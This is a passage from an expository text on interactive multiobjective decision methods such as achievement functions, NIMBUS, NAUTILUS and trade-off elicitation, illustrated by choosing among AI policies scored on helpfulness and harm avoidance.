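The max-min rule can select any of the five policies. For example, if the decision maker asks for (38, 70), P4 scores 0 and every other policy scores below 0, so the rule selects P4. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, gives a general version of this result for a slightly different formula. The general result covers discrete lists of options like this one, and excludes only options where a tiny sacrifice on one objective would bring a huge gain on another.

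### The achievement function

The different formula is necessary because max-min can give a policy the same score as a worse one. Suppose the developer adds a policy with scores of (50, 48). P3 is better, since it is equally helpful and avoids more harm. But with a reference point of (55, 50), both policies get −5, because both are 5 points short on helpfulness and max-min counts only the largest shortfall, so the computer could return either. Wierzbicki therefore recommends using max-min "with extreme care, if at all".

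An *achievement function* fixes this by adding a small second term. If $f_i(x)$ is the score of option $x$ on objective $i$, and $a_i$ is the aspiration level, the basic version is

$$s(x) = \min_i \big(f_i(x) - a_i\big) + \varepsilon \sum_i \big(f_i(x) - a_i\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The first term is the max-min rule, which concentrates on the objective that is furthest below its target (or least above it). The second term, known as the augmentation term, rewards improvement on every objective. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, P3 gets −5.05 and the new policy gets −5.07, so P3 wins. None of the winners in the table changes.

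The size of $\varepsilon$ also determines how large a gain on one objective must be to outweigh a loss on another. With two objectives, a one-point loss on the worse one is outweighed only if the other gains more than $1 + 1/\varepsilon$ points, which is 101 here. For a loss of a tenth of a point, the gain must exceed 10.1 points. Wierzbicki thinks this suits most decision makers, who don't usually mind a very small loss if it brings a considerable improvement elsewhere.

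The value function in the first section, the lower score plus a tenth of the sum, has the same form as an achievement function with a reference point of (0, 0) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. But an achievement function changes whenever the person names new targets.

### Going beyond the target

Goal programming also starts from targets, but picks the option that deviates from them least. Suppose the developer had kept the sixth policy from the first section, which scored (45, 45). If the decision maker asks for exactly those levels, this policy doesn't deviate from the targets, so goal programming can select it even though P3 is better on both values.

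The same thing can happen with targets that are out of reach. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, give an example with two quantities to minimize and targets of 0 and 3. The Pareto optimal options run from (1, 2) to (2, 1). Goal programming returns (1, 3), because the first quantity can't go below 1 and the second matches its target exactly. Nothing in the method favors (1, 2), which is better. Ogryczak and Lahoda trace the problem to goal programmers' assumption that the weights on deviations can't be negative. If a deviation in the good direction has a negative weight, it counts as a reward, and the same software finds (1, 2).

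Goal programming is close to Herbert Simon's account of satisficing from the 1950s. Simon argued that people learn from experience what to aspire to, then search until they find an outcome that meets those aspirations. Wierzbicki accepts this as a description of how people often behave, but thinks software should do better. A *quasi-satisficing* program also tries to meet a person's targets, but keeps improving the result after it has met them.

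Wierzbicki (1980), in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, explains the idea with a boss who sets targets and a staff who prepare plans. There are three possible cases:

- If the targets are out of reach, the staff come as close as they can.
- If the targets are just attainable, with nothing to spare, the staff deliver exactly what the boss requested.
- If the targets are attainable with something to spare, the staff use the surplus to improve on them.

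In the second case, the boss has control. The staff may have opinions about which plan is best, but they don't substitute a different one. In the 1998 account, Wierzbicki says the program "should not outguess its user" by building a model of their preferences. One reason is that those preferences may change during the session. A user who contradicts an earlier answer may have learned something, but a program fitting a model would have to treat the contradiction as an error. RLHF takes the opposite approach, since its reward model is an estimate of what annotators prefer.

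However, the program can't avoid making some choices for the decision maker. If they ask for (35, 35), P2, P3 and P4 all meet the targets. The achievement function picks P3 because it divides the surplus evenly, but the decision maker never asked for an even division. They can correct this by raising one of the targets, though they may not realize that another option is worth seeing.

### Reservation levels and sorting the objectives

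A decision maker can give a reservation level as well as an aspiration level for each objective. The computer then scores each objective separately before combining the results. One version, adapted from Ogryczak and Lahoda, uses the aspiration level $a_i$, the reservation level $b_i$ and

$$u_i(x) = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta\,\dfrac{f_i(x)-a_i}{a_i-b_i} & \text{if } f_i(x) > a_i \\[2ex] \dfrac{f_i(x)-b_i}{a_i-b_i} & \text{if } b_i \le f_i(x) \le a_i \\[2ex] \gamma\,\dfrac{f_i(x)-b_i}{a_i-b_i} & \text{if } f_i(x) < b_i \end{cases}$$

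with $0 < \beta < 1 < \gamma$. An objective gets 0 at its reservation level and 1 at its aspiration level. Because $\beta$ is small and $\gamma$ is large, exceeding the aspiration level earns only a small bonus, while falling below the reservation level carries a heavy penalty. As before, the computer finds the option whose lowest $u_i$ is highest, with a small augmentation term to break ties.

With aspiration levels of (60, 45), the computer originally chose P2. Suppose the decision maker adds that they wouldn't accept less than 40 on either value. P2 scores 38 for harm avoidance, so if $\gamma = 2$, its lowest $u_i$ is 2 × (38 − 40)/5 = −0.8. P3 is halfway between the reservation and aspiration levels for helpfulness and above the aspiration level for harm avoidance, so its lowest $u_i$ is 0.5. The computer now chooses P3.

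If the decision maker set both reservation levels at 60, which no policy reaches, the achievement function would still return an option, with a negative score to show that it misses at least one of the levels.

Some people may find it easier to say what they would change about an option than to name targets from scratch. NIMBUS, an interactive method with web software from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, shows the decision maker an option and asks them to sort the objectives into classes. NIMBUS's *Help* page lists five:

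- improve as much as possible
- improve up to a level that the person specifies
- keep at the current level
- allow to worsen down to a level that the person specifies
- allow to change freely.

Improving a Pareto optimal option on one objective makes it worse on another, so when decision makers sort the objectives, they have to say which one may get worse. For example, someone looking at P3 might ask for as much harm avoidance as possible and allow helpfulness to fall to 35. P4 fits this request, but P5 doesn't, because its helpfulness is only 20.

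The same answers can lead to different options, depending on the scalarization. *Synchronous approach in interactive multiobjective optimization* (2006) proposes using several scalarizations at once. The NIMBUS software can apply up to four, including an achievement function, and shows only the results that differ. Some scalarizations can return options that break the decision maker's limits, so P5 might still appear beside P4. The extra options let the decision maker see how much of a result comes from their answers and how much from the scalarization.

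### Reference points in evolutionary search

So far the computer has had only five policies to choose from. When there are too many options to list, researchers often use an *evolutionary multiobjective algorithm*. It keeps a population of options, creates new ones by combining and altering them, and selects the best to form the next generation.

These algorithms usually try to represent the whole Pareto front, which becomes impractical as objectives are added. Deb, Sundar and colleagues (2006), in *Reference Point Based Multi-Objective Optimization Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, point out that the number of options needed to cover the front at a given density usually grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A reference point directs the search to one part of the front.

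Evolutionary search also addresses a weakness of the original method, which returns one option at a time and shows the decision maker little about nearby alternatives. Wierzbicki's solution was to move the reference point along each objective in turn and rerun the optimization. Deb and colleagues wanted to find a group of nearby options in a single run.

Their algorithm, R-NSGA-II, modifies the selection rule of a popular algorithm called NSGA-II. In each generation, it works as follows:

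1. Combine the current population with the new options and sort them into layers. The first layer contains the options that are Pareto optimal within this group. The second contains those that become Pareto optimal when the first layer is removed, and so on.
2. Fill the next generation one layer at a time, until a layer is too large to fit.
3. For each reference point, rank the options in that layer by their distance from it, giving the closest a rank of 1.
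4. Give each option a *preference distance* equal to its best rank for any of the reference points. Options with lower preference distances have priority.
5. To prevent crowding, pick an option at random and find any others whose scores are almost the same. Give those a very large preference distance, then repeat with another option that the algorithm hasn't yet considered.

The distance in step 3 is

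$$d(x) = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i \left(\frac{f_i(x) - a_i}{f_i^{\max} - f_i^{\min}}\right)^2}$$

where $f_i^{\max}$ and $f_i^{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores in the population. The weights $w_i$ are equal unless the decision maker wants to favour some objectives.

Suppose the five policies form one layer, only two can survive, and the decision maker gives two reference points, (60, 45) and (30, 80). P3 is closest to the first point, followed by P2, and P4 is closest to the second, followed by P5. P3 and P4 therefore have a preference distance of 1, P2 and P5 have 2, and P1 has 4, so P3 and P4 survive.

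The achievement function chose P2 for (60, 45), not P3. The results differ because an ordinary distance counts P2's 10 extra points of helpfulness against it. Goal programming can prefer a clearly worse option. R-NSGA-II avoids this by sorting the options into layers, but within a layer it still penalizes improvement beyond the target.

In one test with two objectives, Deb and colleagues supplied five reference points at once, two attainable and three unattainable, and the algorithm found a cluster of Pareto optimal options near each one. They also report good results with up to 10 objectives. The threshold for "almost the same" in step 5 controls how widely each cluster spreads.

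A decision maker may not want to compare dozens of options after every round. In *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Method*, Ruiz, Luque and colleagues (2015) let the person choose how many to see. Their algorithm, Interactive WASF-GA, creates that many weight vectors and uses each in an achievement function with the same reference point. The options that do best for at least one weight vector form the first layer, the next best form the second, and the algorithm selects layer by layer. The weights make the search approach the front from different directions, which spreads the final options around the part that interests the decision maker.

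Ruiz and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a standard test problem with five objectives to minimize. Their hypothetical decision maker begins with targets between 0.30 and 0.40 and asks for four options, none of which meets any target. The decision maker relaxes all five targets, then relaxes two again, and in the third round accepts an option that still misses every target. This option is better than a similar one from the second round on three objectives and worse on two. The record of the session would not show whether the decision maker had learned what was realistic or had simply lowered their expectations until an option seemed close enough.

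### Inferring the targets from a ranking

Naming numerical targets can be difficult, especially for people who don't know the scales. Barbati and Greco (2026), in *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression*, ask the decision maker to rank a few options instead, and infer both the reference point and the weights. They use a weighted achievement function,

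$$U(x) = (1-\rho)\min_i w_i\big(f_i(x)-a_i\big) + \rho\sum_i w_i\big(f_i(x)-a_i\big)$$

where $\rho$ is usually close to 0. An optimizer looks for weights $w_i$ and aspiration levels $a_i$ that give higher values of $U$ to the options that the person ranked higher. If no values reproduce the ranking exactly, it finds those that need the smallest total correction. The computer then searches for a new option that maximizes $U$, and the decision maker can add it to the ranking for another round.

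Barbati and Greco illustrate the method by choosing from 10 items with a limited budget and three objectives. Of the 584 affordable selections, 14 are Pareto optimal. A formula stands in for the decision maker and ranks four of the 14. The method reproduces this ranking exactly, and its first new suggestion, which scores (24, 21, 18), is the one the formula rates highest. This is encouraging, but it is a single example without a human participant, and a random pick from the other 10 Pareto optimal selections would have had a one in 10 chance of being right.

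The inferred numbers are much less reliable than the suggestion. One set of weights that fits the ranking is 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34. Another puts 0.75 on the first objective and about 0.13 on each of the others. The ranking also fits every value of $\rho$ that the researchers tried, including 1, which turns the function into a weighted sum. Four ranked options therefore can't show whether this decision maker has target levels.

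Even a complete ranking would not identify the reference point. Barbati and Greco explain that if every $w_i a_i$ changes by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. In the running example with equal weights, reference points of (60, 45) and (55, 40) put the five policies in the same order. They therefore describe an inferred reference point as one representative of a family. It can guide the next search, but a developer shouldn't report it as the level of harm avoidance that people want.

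### How the method can go wrong

The same property creates a problem when people name their own targets. With the basic achievement function and two objectives, only the gap between the targets affects the choice. A decision maker who asks for (100, 85) gets P2, and so does one who asks for (60, 45). Someone who demands the ideal point, (90, 90), hasn't indicated which compromise they prefer, so the formula determines it. They get P3, as would someone content with (45, 45).

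Some of Wierzbicki's versions divide each difference by the distance between the target and the best possible score, so a target near the top of the range has more influence. (60, 45) still selects P2, but (85, 70) now selects P1, because the decision maker seems to be insisting on helpfulness. They may have meant this, or they may just have been optimistic about both values. Showing people the ideal and nadir points first makes such misunderstandings less likely, but people still can't tell from those points which combinations of scores are possible.

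The result also depends on the units. Suppose the testers had scored harm avoidance out of 200 instead of 100, doubling every score, and the decision maker had doubled the harm avoidance target to match. With the original target of (60, 45) rescaled this way, P2's shortfall of 7 points becomes 14, while P3's shortfall of 10 points on helpfulness doesn't change. Max-min now picks P3 instead of P2, although the decision maker's preferences haven't changed.

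Dividing each difference by the range between the nadir and ideal points removes the effect of the units, but requires a good estimate of the nadir point. If an analyst thought that the worst harm avoidance score on the front was 45 rather than 20, P2's shortfall would be 7/45, or 0.156 of the range, and P3's would be 10/70, or 0.143, so P3 would win again. The usual shortcut for finding the nadir point can cause this kind of error with three or more objectives. In 1979 Wierzbicki conceded that the choice of scales affects the result, but considered the effect merely technical because the decision maker can revise the targets if they dislike the option. That defence is reasonable only if the decision maker goes through several rounds instead of accepting the first option.

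People may also stay too close to where they started, which psychologists call *anchoring*. *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997) describes an experiment in which people solved a problem with three objectives using two interactive methods. The starting point influenced their final choice with Zionts and Wallenius's method but had no significant effect with a free search method. The researchers suggest that a method's structure affects how strongly it anchors people.

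The finding is somewhat reassuring for the reference point method, which, like free search, lets people jump to any part of the front. However, the experiment tested the starting point, not a target that the person had chosen, and people might be more attached to their own first target. A developer could check for this by asking the decision maker to begin again from a very different reference point, or by using R-NSGA-II to explore two reference points together.

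A long list of values makes this harder. Wierzbicki cites psychological studies suggesting that people can't evaluate more than seven to nine separate outcomes at once. Graphs can help when the numbers form a series. In a 50-year forestry model, for example, a user can draw the desired wood production as one curve instead of setting 50 targets. Scores for different human values don't form a series, so a developer with 20 values would probably have to group them first.

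The basic method doesn't guarantee that a session will converge on any option, let alone the person's best one. A decision maker could move from P3 to P4 to get more harm avoidance, return to P3 because P4 isn't helpful enough, and repeat this indefinitely. Wierzbicki regards some wandering as useful, because people need to learn what is possible before they choose, and with enough learning the choice may become obvious. He adds that once people's preferences have settled, an analyst can switch to a version of the method with proven convergence. Ogryczak and Lahoda note that classical interactive procedures, including Zionts and Wallenius's, assume stable and consistent preferences from the start.

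## Asking what a person would give up, and ways to avoid the question

In several of the earliest interactive methods, the analyst asks how much of one objective the person would give up for one more unit of another, from a given starting point. This amount is called a *trade-off rate*. A person who names target levels instead never has to state one.

Suppose the decision maker is considering P3, which scores 50 on both values, and would give up at most half a point of helpfulness for one more point of harm avoidance. Their trade-off rate is 0.5. If they moved to P4, they would lose 12 points of helpfulness and gain 20 points of harm avoidance. That is 0.6 points of helpfulness lost per point of harm avoidance gained, so they refuse. If they moved to P2, they would gain 20 points of helpfulness and lose 12 points of harm avoidance. At a rate of 0.5, those 12 points are worth only 6 points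 of helpfulness, so they accept.

At P2, harm avoidance is down to 38, and the decision maker has become more protective of it. Their rate is now 1.5. Moving to P1 would gain another 20 points of helpfulness, but the 18 points of harm avoidance they would lose are worth 27 points of helpfulness to them, so they stay at P2.

A developer who had asked only once, at P3, would have valued those 18 points at 9 and gone on to P1. A constant rate of 0.5 is equivalent to a weighted sum with weights of two thirds on helpfulness and one third on harm avoidance, and no weighted sum ranks P2 first. The developer therefore has to repeat the question whenever the decision maker moves.

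### The person's rate and the rate on offer

If the decision maker has a smooth value function $U$, their trade-off rate at option $x$ is

$$m(x) = \frac{\partial U/\partial f_2}{\partial U/\partial f_1}$$

where $f_1$ is helpfulness and $f_2$ is harm avoidance. The numerator is the value of slightly more harm avoidance, and the denominator is the value of slightly more helpfulness.

The Pareto front also has a rate, which depends on what is attainable and not on anyone's preferences. Moving from P3 toward P4 gains one point of harm avoidance for every 0.6 points of helpfulness lost. Authors use different terms for the two rates. Miettinen (1994), in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, calls the person's rate the "marginal rate of substitution" and the slope of the front the "trade-off rate".

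If more harm avoidance requires giving up less than the decision maker would accept, they should get more of it, and if it requires giving up more, they should consider settling for less harm avoidance. On a smooth front, the rate required and the rate they would accept are equal at the best option.

A rate is exact only for very small moves, and the steps between these policies are large. Analysts usually assume that the value function is *concave*, which implies that people will give up less and less helpfulness for each extra point of harm avoidance as harm avoidance rises and helpfulness falls. Refusals based on a rate are then safe. The 20 extra points of harm avoidance at P4 are worth at most 10 points of helpfulness, so P4 can't be an improvement on P3. Acceptances need a check, because the rate rises as harm avoidance falls. Moving from P3 to P2 loses 12 points of harm avoidance,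 but even at the higher rate of 1.5 these are worth 18 points of helpfulness, less than the 20 gained.

Few people can state a rate directly. Miettinen describes a procedure in which the analyst looks for two options that the decision maker likes equally. For example, a developer could ask how far helpfulness would have to fall from 50 to offset a rise in harm avoidance from 50 to 54. If the decision maker says it would have to fall to 48, the rate is about 2/4, or 0.5. Smaller changes would give a more accurate rate in theory, but people can't perceive very small differences. Miettinen cites an example in which this limit makes a session end at the wrong option.

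### Three methods built on trade-off rates

The method in *An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization* by Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg uses the person's trade-off rates to decide where to search next. The person picks one objective as a reference, preferably one in familiar units, and gives a rate between it and each of the others. If the reference is helpfulness and the rate is 0.5, the computer builds a temporary formula, helpfulness plus 0.5 times harm avoidance, and finds the option that maximizes it. When the search starts from P3, that option is P1.

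The formula is only reliable near P3, so the computer shows several points on the way from P3 to P1, and the decision maker picks the best. Of the five policies, only P2 lies in between, and the decision maker picks it. The developer then asks for a new rate, and the answer is 1.5. P5 scores best under the formula at that rate, but the decision maker prefers P2 to P3, P4 and P5, so the session ends.

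Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg assume that the person has a smooth, concave value function and that the computer can blend any two attainable options into a third, which it can't do with five separate policies. Miettinen reports their claim that, under these assumptions, the error at least halves in each of the early rounds, though nobody knows how many rounds count as early. Later work found that inconsistent answers slow the method down but, under certain assumptions, don't stop it from converging.

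The main difficulty is answering the question. Miettinen repeats the example of a politician who must say how much extra unemployment would exactly offset a one per cent fall in inflation. With eight values, a developer would need seven such answers in every round. The computer may also show points along the way that are not Pareto optimal, so the decision maker could end up with an option that another one beats.

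In the *surrogate worth trade-off method*, which Haimes and Hall published in 1974, the computer supplies the rate and the person reacts to it. Haimes and Freedman (1975), in *The surrogate worth tradeoff method in static multiple objective problems*, extended the method and studied how people's reactions relate to the rates. In a later interactive version that Miettinen describes, the computer maximizes one objective while keeping each of the others above a floor. The calculation also gives the rate, which is how much the first objective would gain if a floor were one point lower.

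The analyst then asks how desirable this trade is, on a scale from −10 to 10, where 0 means that the person is indifferent. If $W_i$ is the answer for objective $i$, one version replaces the floor $\varepsilon_i$ with

$$\varepsilon_i - t\,W_i\,\Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is an amount of change that the person considers meaningful and $t$ is the step size. The computer tries several values of $t$, and the person chooses among the results.

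Suppose the floor for harm avoidance is 50, which gives P3. The developer explains that moving to P2 would add 1.67 points of helpfulness for each point of harm avoidance given up. The decision maker would have accepted much less, so they answer 8. The computer lowers the floor to 38 and returns P2. Moving from there towards P1 would add only 1.11 points of helpfulness per point given up, which is less than the 1.5 they now require, so they answer −3. They also dislike the trade back to P3, and the session ends.

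Reacting to a trade is probably easier than inventing one. But Miettinen doubts that people can use 21 possible answers consistently, and mentions a proposal to cut them to five. Careless wording can also lead someone to give an answer with the wrong sign. The mathematics requires a smooth front with a single slope at each point, but at P3 the slope is 0.6 in one direction and 1.67 in the other, so the developer would have to ask about each neighbouring policy separately.

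Zionts and Wallenius simplified the answers further. The analyst offers a trade, and the person says whether they like it. In the basic version, the value function is a weighted sum with unknown weights, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. The computer picks new weights from those that remain, finds the option that scores best under them, and offers trades from that option. Zionts and Wallenius proved that this converges. They also considered concave value functions, and by 1983 they had extended the method to some of them.

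The decision maker in the example violates the assumption of fixed weights. Let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on harm avoidance. Refusing to move from P3 to P4 implies that $w$ is above 0.625. Accepting the move to P2 implies only that it is above 0.375. Refusing to move from P2 to P1 implies that it is below 0.474, which contradicts the first answer.

When no weights remain, the computer discards the oldest answers until some do. Here it would drop the refusal of P4, leaving weights between 0.375 and 0.474, all of which select P5. But this decision maker wouldn't move to P5 even from P3, because they would lose 30 points of helpfulness to gain 40 points of harm avoidance, which they value at no more than 20 points of helpfulness. Their answers were consistent, but their trade-off rate changed between P3 and P2, which the weighted sum can't represent.

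In practice, the developer would not get this far, because the computer generates options by maximizing weighted sums and would show only P1 and P5. Miettinen says this is the method's weakness and adds that users in one experiment felt they had no control over the method.

### Asking only what may get worse

The step method, STEM, does not require a value function or a trade-off rate. The person says which objectives are good enough to relax, and by how much. A round has four steps:

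1. The computer finds the option closest to the ideal point, judging each option by its largest weighted shortfall. The weights depend on the range of each objective.
2. The decision maker compares this option with the ideal point and names one or more objectives that may get worse, with a limit for each.
3. The computer rules out options that break those limits or are worse than the current option on any other objective.
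4. It sets the weights of the relaxed objectives to zero and searches again.

Both objectives in the example have the same range, so their weights are equal. The largest shortfall from (90, 90) is 40 for P3, 52 for P2 and P4, and 70 for P1 and P5, so the session starts at P3. If the decision maker allows harm avoidance to fall by up to 12, only P2 and P3 remain, and the computer returns P2 because it is more helpful. If they allow a fall of up to 10, only P3 remains.

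The decision maker has to say how much to give up before knowing what they will gain. Someone who offers 10 points at P3 gains nothing and doesn't find out that offering 2 more would have added 20 points of helpfulness. Miettinen points out that specifying the amounts can be difficult, and that the person can't withdraw a limit after setting it. STEM also fails if the person is dissatisfied with every objective, because then there is nothing to relax.

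### Swing weights and even swaps

Decision analysts outside optimization also ask about sacrifices, but usually with a fixed list of options. In *swing weighting*, the person imagines an option with the worst score on every objective and says which objective they would most like to raise to its best score. That change, or swing, gets 100 points, and the person rates the swings on the other objectives relative to it.

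For the five policies, the imaginary option scores (20, 20). Suppose the decision maker would first raise harm avoidance to 90, which gets 100 points, and rates raising helpfulness to 90 at 80 points. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.556 for harm avoidance and 0.444 for helpfulness. These weights have a clear meaning because the decision maker knows the size of each swing. If the developer removed P5, the best harm avoidance score would fall to 70, and that swing should get fewer points.

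However, the result is still a weighted sum, so it selects P5 in this case and can never select P2. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, add that swing weighting makes people judge every swing against a reference in one direction only, which can bias the answers. They also discuss earlier research in which splitting an objective into parts increased its total weight, because people tend to start from equal weights and adjust them too little. A developer who replaced harm avoidance with "physical harm" and "emotional harm" might give it more weight without intending to.

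An *even swap* compares options without weights. The analyst changes an option on one objective and asks what change on another would exactly make up for it. To compare P2 with P3, the developer could ask the decision maker to imagine that P3's harm avoidance fell from 50 to 38, the same as P2's. The developer would then ask how helpful P3 would have to be for them to like it as much as before. If they say 60, P3 is as good to them as an imaginary policy with scores of (60, 38). P2 scores (70, 38), so it is better.

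This answer covers the whole 12-point drop, so the developer doesn't need to assume that the rate is constant. It implies an average rate of 0.83, between the 0.5 at P3 and the 1.5 at P2. With more objectives, the analyst can use swaps to make all the options equal on one objective and then ignore it. But each swap requires a precise answer, and comparing many options on many objectives would take many swaps.

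### Why people dislike making trade-offs

Aloysius, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *User Acceptance of Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, asked 153 people to evaluate decision software that collected preferences either by pairwise comparison or by absolute measurement but was otherwise identical. Participants felt more internal conflict with pairwise comparison, thought it took more effort and was less accurate, and were less willing to use it.

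*NAUTILUS Framework* (Miettinen and Ruiz, 2016) cites this experiment as evidence that explicit trade-offs make people feel more conflicted. This interpretation is reasonable because a comparison, unlike an absolute rating, forces a person to favour one thing over another. But the experiment didn't test trade-off rates, so it can't show how much worse a question about unemployment and inflation would be.

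Kottemann and Davis, in *Decisional Conflict and User Acceptance of Multicriteria Decision‐Making Aids*, had already proposed that decisional conflict explains why people usually prefer unsophisticated methods. Ruiz, Ruiz and colleagues (2019), in *NAUTILUS Navigator*, cite other studies in which difficult trade-offs made decisions less accurate and made people want to withdraw. If so, the questions that give an analyst the most precise information may also get the least reliable answers.

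People's dislike of losses can also keep them at the starting point. Suppose someone values a point of harm avoidance at 0.7 points of helpfulness but feels every loss twice as strongly as a gain. If they start at P3 and consider moving to P4, they would gain 20 points of harm avoidance, worth 14 points of helpfulness, but the 12 points of helpfulness they would lose feel like 24, so they stay. If they start at P4 and consider moving to P3, they would gain 12 points of helpfulness but lose harm avoidance worth 14, which feels like 28, so they stay there too. Without the extra weight on losses, they would choose P4 from either starting point.

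This could help explain why *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* found significant anchoring with Zionts and Wallenius's method but not with free search. Sun and colleagues instead emphasize that Zionts and Wallenius's method usually gives people a fixed starting point and free search doesn't.

Their own experiment, with 320 people, shows that a starting point can distort answers even when nobody has to sacrifice anything. They studied a common way of measuring how value rises with a score, in which the analyst asks which score is halfway in value between the worst and the best, and suggests one to start from. For harm avoidance, a developer might suggest 55, and someone whose real answer is 40 might only come down to 48. In the experiment, the suggested score changed people's value functions and the overall values of the options.

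Not suggesting a number reduced the effect, and so did suggesting a second number from the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues warn that people may overcorrect if the second number is implausible, and that using this technique repeatedly tires them.

### Starting from a poor point and improving everything

The NAUTILUS family of methods avoids losses during the search. Most interactive methods show the person only Pareto optimal options, so improving one objective means worsening another. *NAUTILUS method* (Miettinen, Eskelinen and colleagues, 2010) instead starts from the nadir point, which is (20, 20) in the example. From there, every objective can improve at every step, and only the last point is Pareto optimal.

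The decision maker first chooses the number of steps. In each step, the computer finds a Pareto optimal option to aim for and moves part of the way towards it. Miettinen and Ruiz give the formula

$$z^{h} = \frac{n_h - 1}{n_h}\,z^{h-1} + \frac{1}{n_h}\,f^{h}$$

where $z^{h-1}$ is the previous point, $z^h$ is the new one, $f^h$ contains the scores of the option that the computer is aiming for, and $n_h$ is the number of steps left, including the current one. With three steps left, the computer goes a third of the way. With two left, it goes half of the remaining distance, and in the last step it reaches the option.

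The decision maker influences which option to aim for by saying which objectives they most want to improve, for example by dividing 100 points among them. The computer then finds that option with an achievement function that uses the current point as the reference point.

Suppose the decision maker chooses three steps from (20, 20) and gives each value 50 points. The computer aims for P3 and moves a third of the way, to

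$$\tfrac{2}{3}(20, 20) + \tfrac{1}{3}(50, 50) = (30, 30)$$

The decision maker now wants more helpfulness and gives it 80 of the 100 points. The computer aims for P2 and moves half of the way, to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(30, 30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(70, 38) = (50, 34)$$

They keep the same aim for the last step, which takes them to P2.

Each intermediate point is a set of minimum scores that the final policy will meet, not a policy that anyone could use. A policy is still *reachable* if it is at least as good as the current point on both values and better on one.

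| Step | Aim | New point | Becomes unreachable | Still reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (20, 20) | | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 |
| 1 | P3 | (30, 30) | P1, P5 | P2, P3, P4 |
| 2 | P2 | (50, 34) | P4 | P2, P3 |
| 3 | P2 | (70, 38) | P3 | P2 |

Both scores rise at every step, but fewer options remain. Miettinen and Ruiz describe this as the drawback of avoiding trade-offs. The computer therefore shows the range of scores the decision maker can still reach on each objective. After the first step, helpfulness and harm avoidance can both still reach 70. After the second, helpfulness still can, but harm avoidance can't exceed 50. Someone who regrets losing P4 can go back a step and divide the points differently. They can also add steps to approach the front more slowly.

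The size of the steps matters when people are still learning what they want. The even split in the first step ruled out P1 and P5, although the decision maker had not expressed any opinion about them. With six steps instead of three, the first point would have been (25, 25), which also rules them out. In this example, any even improvement from the nadir point rules them out, because P1 and P5 each have the worst score on one value. A person who might want an extreme policy should start from a point below the nadir, which the method allows.

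Other versions differ in what the person does. In E-NAUTILUS, they choose among several possible next steps instead of dividing points among objectives. In NAUTILUS Navigator, the movement is continuous, and the person sets target levels and a speed from 1 to 5, then watches the reachable ranges shrink. They can stop at any time, turn back, or set limits that the final option must meet. The computer works out a representative set of Pareto optimal options beforehand, so the person doesn't have to wait, even if each option took hours to calculate. This would suit AI developers, who can't train a new model every time someone changes their mind.

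### Naming the objective to improve

People may find it easier to say "fewer crossings, please" than to set targets or divide points. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (Speziali, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) presents a method built around such requests. The city of Amsterdam wanted a route planner for people with limited mobility, and interviews showed that these users would interact with it only a couple of times before settling for a satisfactory route.

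The method, PG-IPRO, starts by showing the user one Pareto optimal route. The user names an objective to improve or relax. The computer tracks which combinations of scores it has already found or ruled out. It picks an unexplored region that could satisfy the request and searches there for a new Pareto optimal route. The user compares the new route with the best one so far, keeps whichever they prefer, and can make another request.

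The computer picks the region closest to the point halfway between the current route and the best possible route for the requested objective. Speziali and colleagues also describe a version that stays near the current route, but they mostly use the halfway version because it avoids very small improvements.

Their real example is a trip in the Osdorp-Midden district with two objectives, distance and number of crossings, and seven Pareto optimal routes. A user on the 603-metre route, which has five crossings, could avoid one crossing by walking another 100 metres. Avoiding a second would take 225 metres more, and a third another 407. The user never has to say how many metres a crossing is worth. But a user who accepts the first detour and refuses the second shows that avoiding the first crossing is worth at least 100 metres to them, and avoiding the second is worth less than 225.

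The same approach would work with the five policies. Starting from P3, the decision maker asks for more helpfulness, sees P2 and accepts it. They ask again, see P1 and keep P2. They reach the same policy as before without giving a rate of 0.5 or 1.5.

Speziali and colleagues compared PG-IPRO with a method that estimates the user's value function from pairwise comparisons and chooses each question by how much information it is expected to provide. They tested both methods on 300 simulated users with two artificial fronts of 30 options, and on 50 simulated users with the Amsterdam routes. PG-IPRO found better options in the first few rounds, and the other method then caught up. PG-IPRO had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 4.7 seconds on average to find a route, while the other method needed all the routes in advance, and finding them took 70 seconds.

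The comparison in early rounds somewhat favours PG-IPRO, because its users name an objective and then compare options in each round, while users of the other method only compare options. The simulated users had fixed value functions with a little random noise. They didn't get tired, dislike losses or change their minds, so the tests can't show whether people would find the questions easier. Speziali and colleagues plan to test PG-IPRO on real users. They also suggest using it to align AI with human ethical standards, where each new option could take much longer than 4.7 seconds to produce.

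### When people refuse to trade

Some people won't name a trade-off rate. If a developer asks them how much extra helpfulness would make up for a slightly higher risk of serious harm, they say that no amount would. Psychologists call a value that someone treats this way a *sacred value*.

An analyst who believes in value functions may regard the refusal as an error. Taken literally, it implies a lexicographic order with harm avoidance first, which few people would accept once they saw the results. People who refuse may instead object to trading away other people's safety, or they may not realize that every policy in the table already compromises between the two values.

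But a refusal can also give the developer information that a numerical answer would not. The developer can investigate by asking what losses the person would accept from several starting points. Suppose a person at P3 refuses to accept harm avoidance below 50.

- If they would accept a fall from 70 to 50 at P4, but still nothing below 50, they have a reservation level. The developer should treat it as a minimum and not try to convert it into a rate.
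- If they refuse to go below 70 at P4 and below 38 at P2, their limit depends on where they start. They probably dislike losses in general, and the developer has learned little about harm avoidance.
- If they want to move to P5 from every starting point, whatever the cost, their ranking really is lexicographic. Miettinen, in *Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization*, notes that trading off is impossible with such a ranking, but that some people do make decisions this way.

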